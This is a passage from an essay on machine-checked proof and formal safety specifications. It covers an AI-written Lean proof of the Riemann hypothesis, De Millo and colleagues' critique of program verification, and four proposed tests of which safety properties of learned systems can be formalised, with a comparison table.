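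One of their examples of a mistaken proof is Hans Rademacher's 1945 attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The proof has 17 million lines, so hardly anyone will read it through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the people who know Lean best had full confidence in the proof a day after its release. This refutes the claim that people cannot come to trust a proof they do not read.

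Other checks took the place of reading. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the vetted statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended on only three standard axioms.

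Much of this was social, as De Millo and colleagues would probably point out. People also had to decide which checking programs to trust. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how powerful AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program on which everything else relies, and in other checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

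But a practice can be social without its results depending on the situation. Anyone who repeats the checks on Alpöge's proof should get the same answer, whereas two drivers who meet at a junction have to work out afresh who goes first. Computer arithmetic is similar to proof. According to *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof*, engineers had to negotiate its standard rather than deduce it from mathematics, but two machines that follow the standard will round the same sum in the same way. The claim that proof is a social practice is therefore true, but it does little to undermine formal specifications.

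Another argument by De Millo and colleagues has lasted much better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Machine-checked mathematics has the same step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

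for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement but not any proof of it. Anyone who knows Lean would notice the slip, but other statements rest on far more text. An AI-generated library for the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, contains about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thought the existence of a proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

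In mathematics, a successful proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A proof is much poorer evidence that a safety specification expresses what people wanted. If an engineer forgets a condition, the specification usually becomes weaker and easier to prove. For example, a program could satisfy an incomplete specification by always returning an empty list.

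A proof also covers only its mathematical model. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes VIPER, a microprocessor from a British defence laboratory. Its developers set out to specify it formally and prove that the detailed design met the specification, because testing cannot rule out every bug. Even a perfect proof of this kind covers the design and not the physical chip. Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* recounts the philosopher James Fetzer's view that program verification was a "category mistake" because verified programs have to run on imperfect physical machines. His view goes too far, because a proof that removes design errors is valuable even if the hardware sometimes fails. For a learned system, though, the gap between model and machine is wider, because the physical part includes cameras that get dirty.

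De Millo and colleagues also warned against taking too much comfort in a proof. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors, because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". De Millo and colleagues called the danger the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse it fails when it does. An engineer who has proved something about a network should still keep a way to stop the system if it fails.

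### Four tests

No published work appears to set out in general which safety properties of learned systems will formalise well. The following four tests are an original synthesis of the cases above, and neither Goguen nor any of the other authors proposed them:

- **Measurement:** people or instruments can measure the terms of the property without judging case by case.
- **Record:** someone can tell from a record of what happened whether the system violated the property.
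- **Margin:** a conservative version of the property leaves the system usable.
- **Monitoring:** engineers can find out during operation whether the assumptions still hold.

The measurement test excludes properties whose meaning people settle in the situation or apply by tacit skill. The record test is separate because an exact property is of little use if nobody can check afterwards whether the system met it. "No payment without approval" is exact, but it fails this test if managers approve invoices by telephone. The margin test is included because safety does not require complete formalisation. The monitoring test addresses the premise that nobody can list the situations in advance. An engineer who cannot foresee a situation may still be able to detect that an assumption has failed.

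Here is how six of the properties fare:

| Property | Measurement | Record | Margin | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness within ε of a picture | Yes, once someone has chosen ε | Yes, a counterexample is a specific input | Partly, since a larger ε tends to lower accuracy | Yes, but most new pictures fall outside the regions the proof covers |
| ACAS Xu: no "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead | Yes | Yes | Probably, at the cost of some needless turns | Mostly, within the accuracy of the instruments |
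| Safe following distance | Yes, once someone has chosen the braking rates | Yes | Usually, but less well in dense traffic | Partly, because grip and other cars' braking vary |
| Approval before payment | Yes, if approval is a fixed form | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the log | Yes, doubtful cases can go to a person | Yes, by checking that no payment bypasses the monitor |
| Yielding appropriately | No | Partly, from video that someone has to interpret | Partly, because waiting can block or mislead others | Poorly, because people's expectations change |
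| No harmful advice | No | Seldom, because the effects come later and out of sight | No, because refusing everything is useless and can do harm | Poorly |

Some of these entries are debatable. Engineers could reasonably disagree about the margin for a following distance, for example, and the answer would differ between a quiet motorway and a city ring road. People also settle the meaning of "usable" in practice, as Rene's company learned from its customers. Choosing a specification still requires judgement, but the tests separate the judgements that someone can make once, before the system operates, from those that someone would have to keep making.

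The tests also measure how well a property can be formalised, not how much it matters. Avoiding harmful advice does worst in the table, although it matters more than robustness, which does fairly well. A developer who chose properties only by these tests would prove robustness to small changes in brightness and neglect more important properties.

Developers can often split off a checkable part of a property that fails the measurement test. "Yield appropriately" fails, but "do not drive forward while a person is within two metres of the front bumper" passes, and a program can check it from the car's sensors, provided they have detected the person. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a developer could require that it never state a dose above the maximum on the packet. Each condition rules out some of the worst failures without capturing the whole original requirement, and people can keep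 judging the rest from samples and complaints.

Organisations can also change the setting until the system satisfies a property, as regulators do when they allow a lane-keeping system only on roads without pedestrians. People then have to adapt to the formula, and some useful activity may disappear. A company could limit its chatbot to questions about train times, which would make "no harmful advice" much easier to specify because the chatbot would give hardly any advice.
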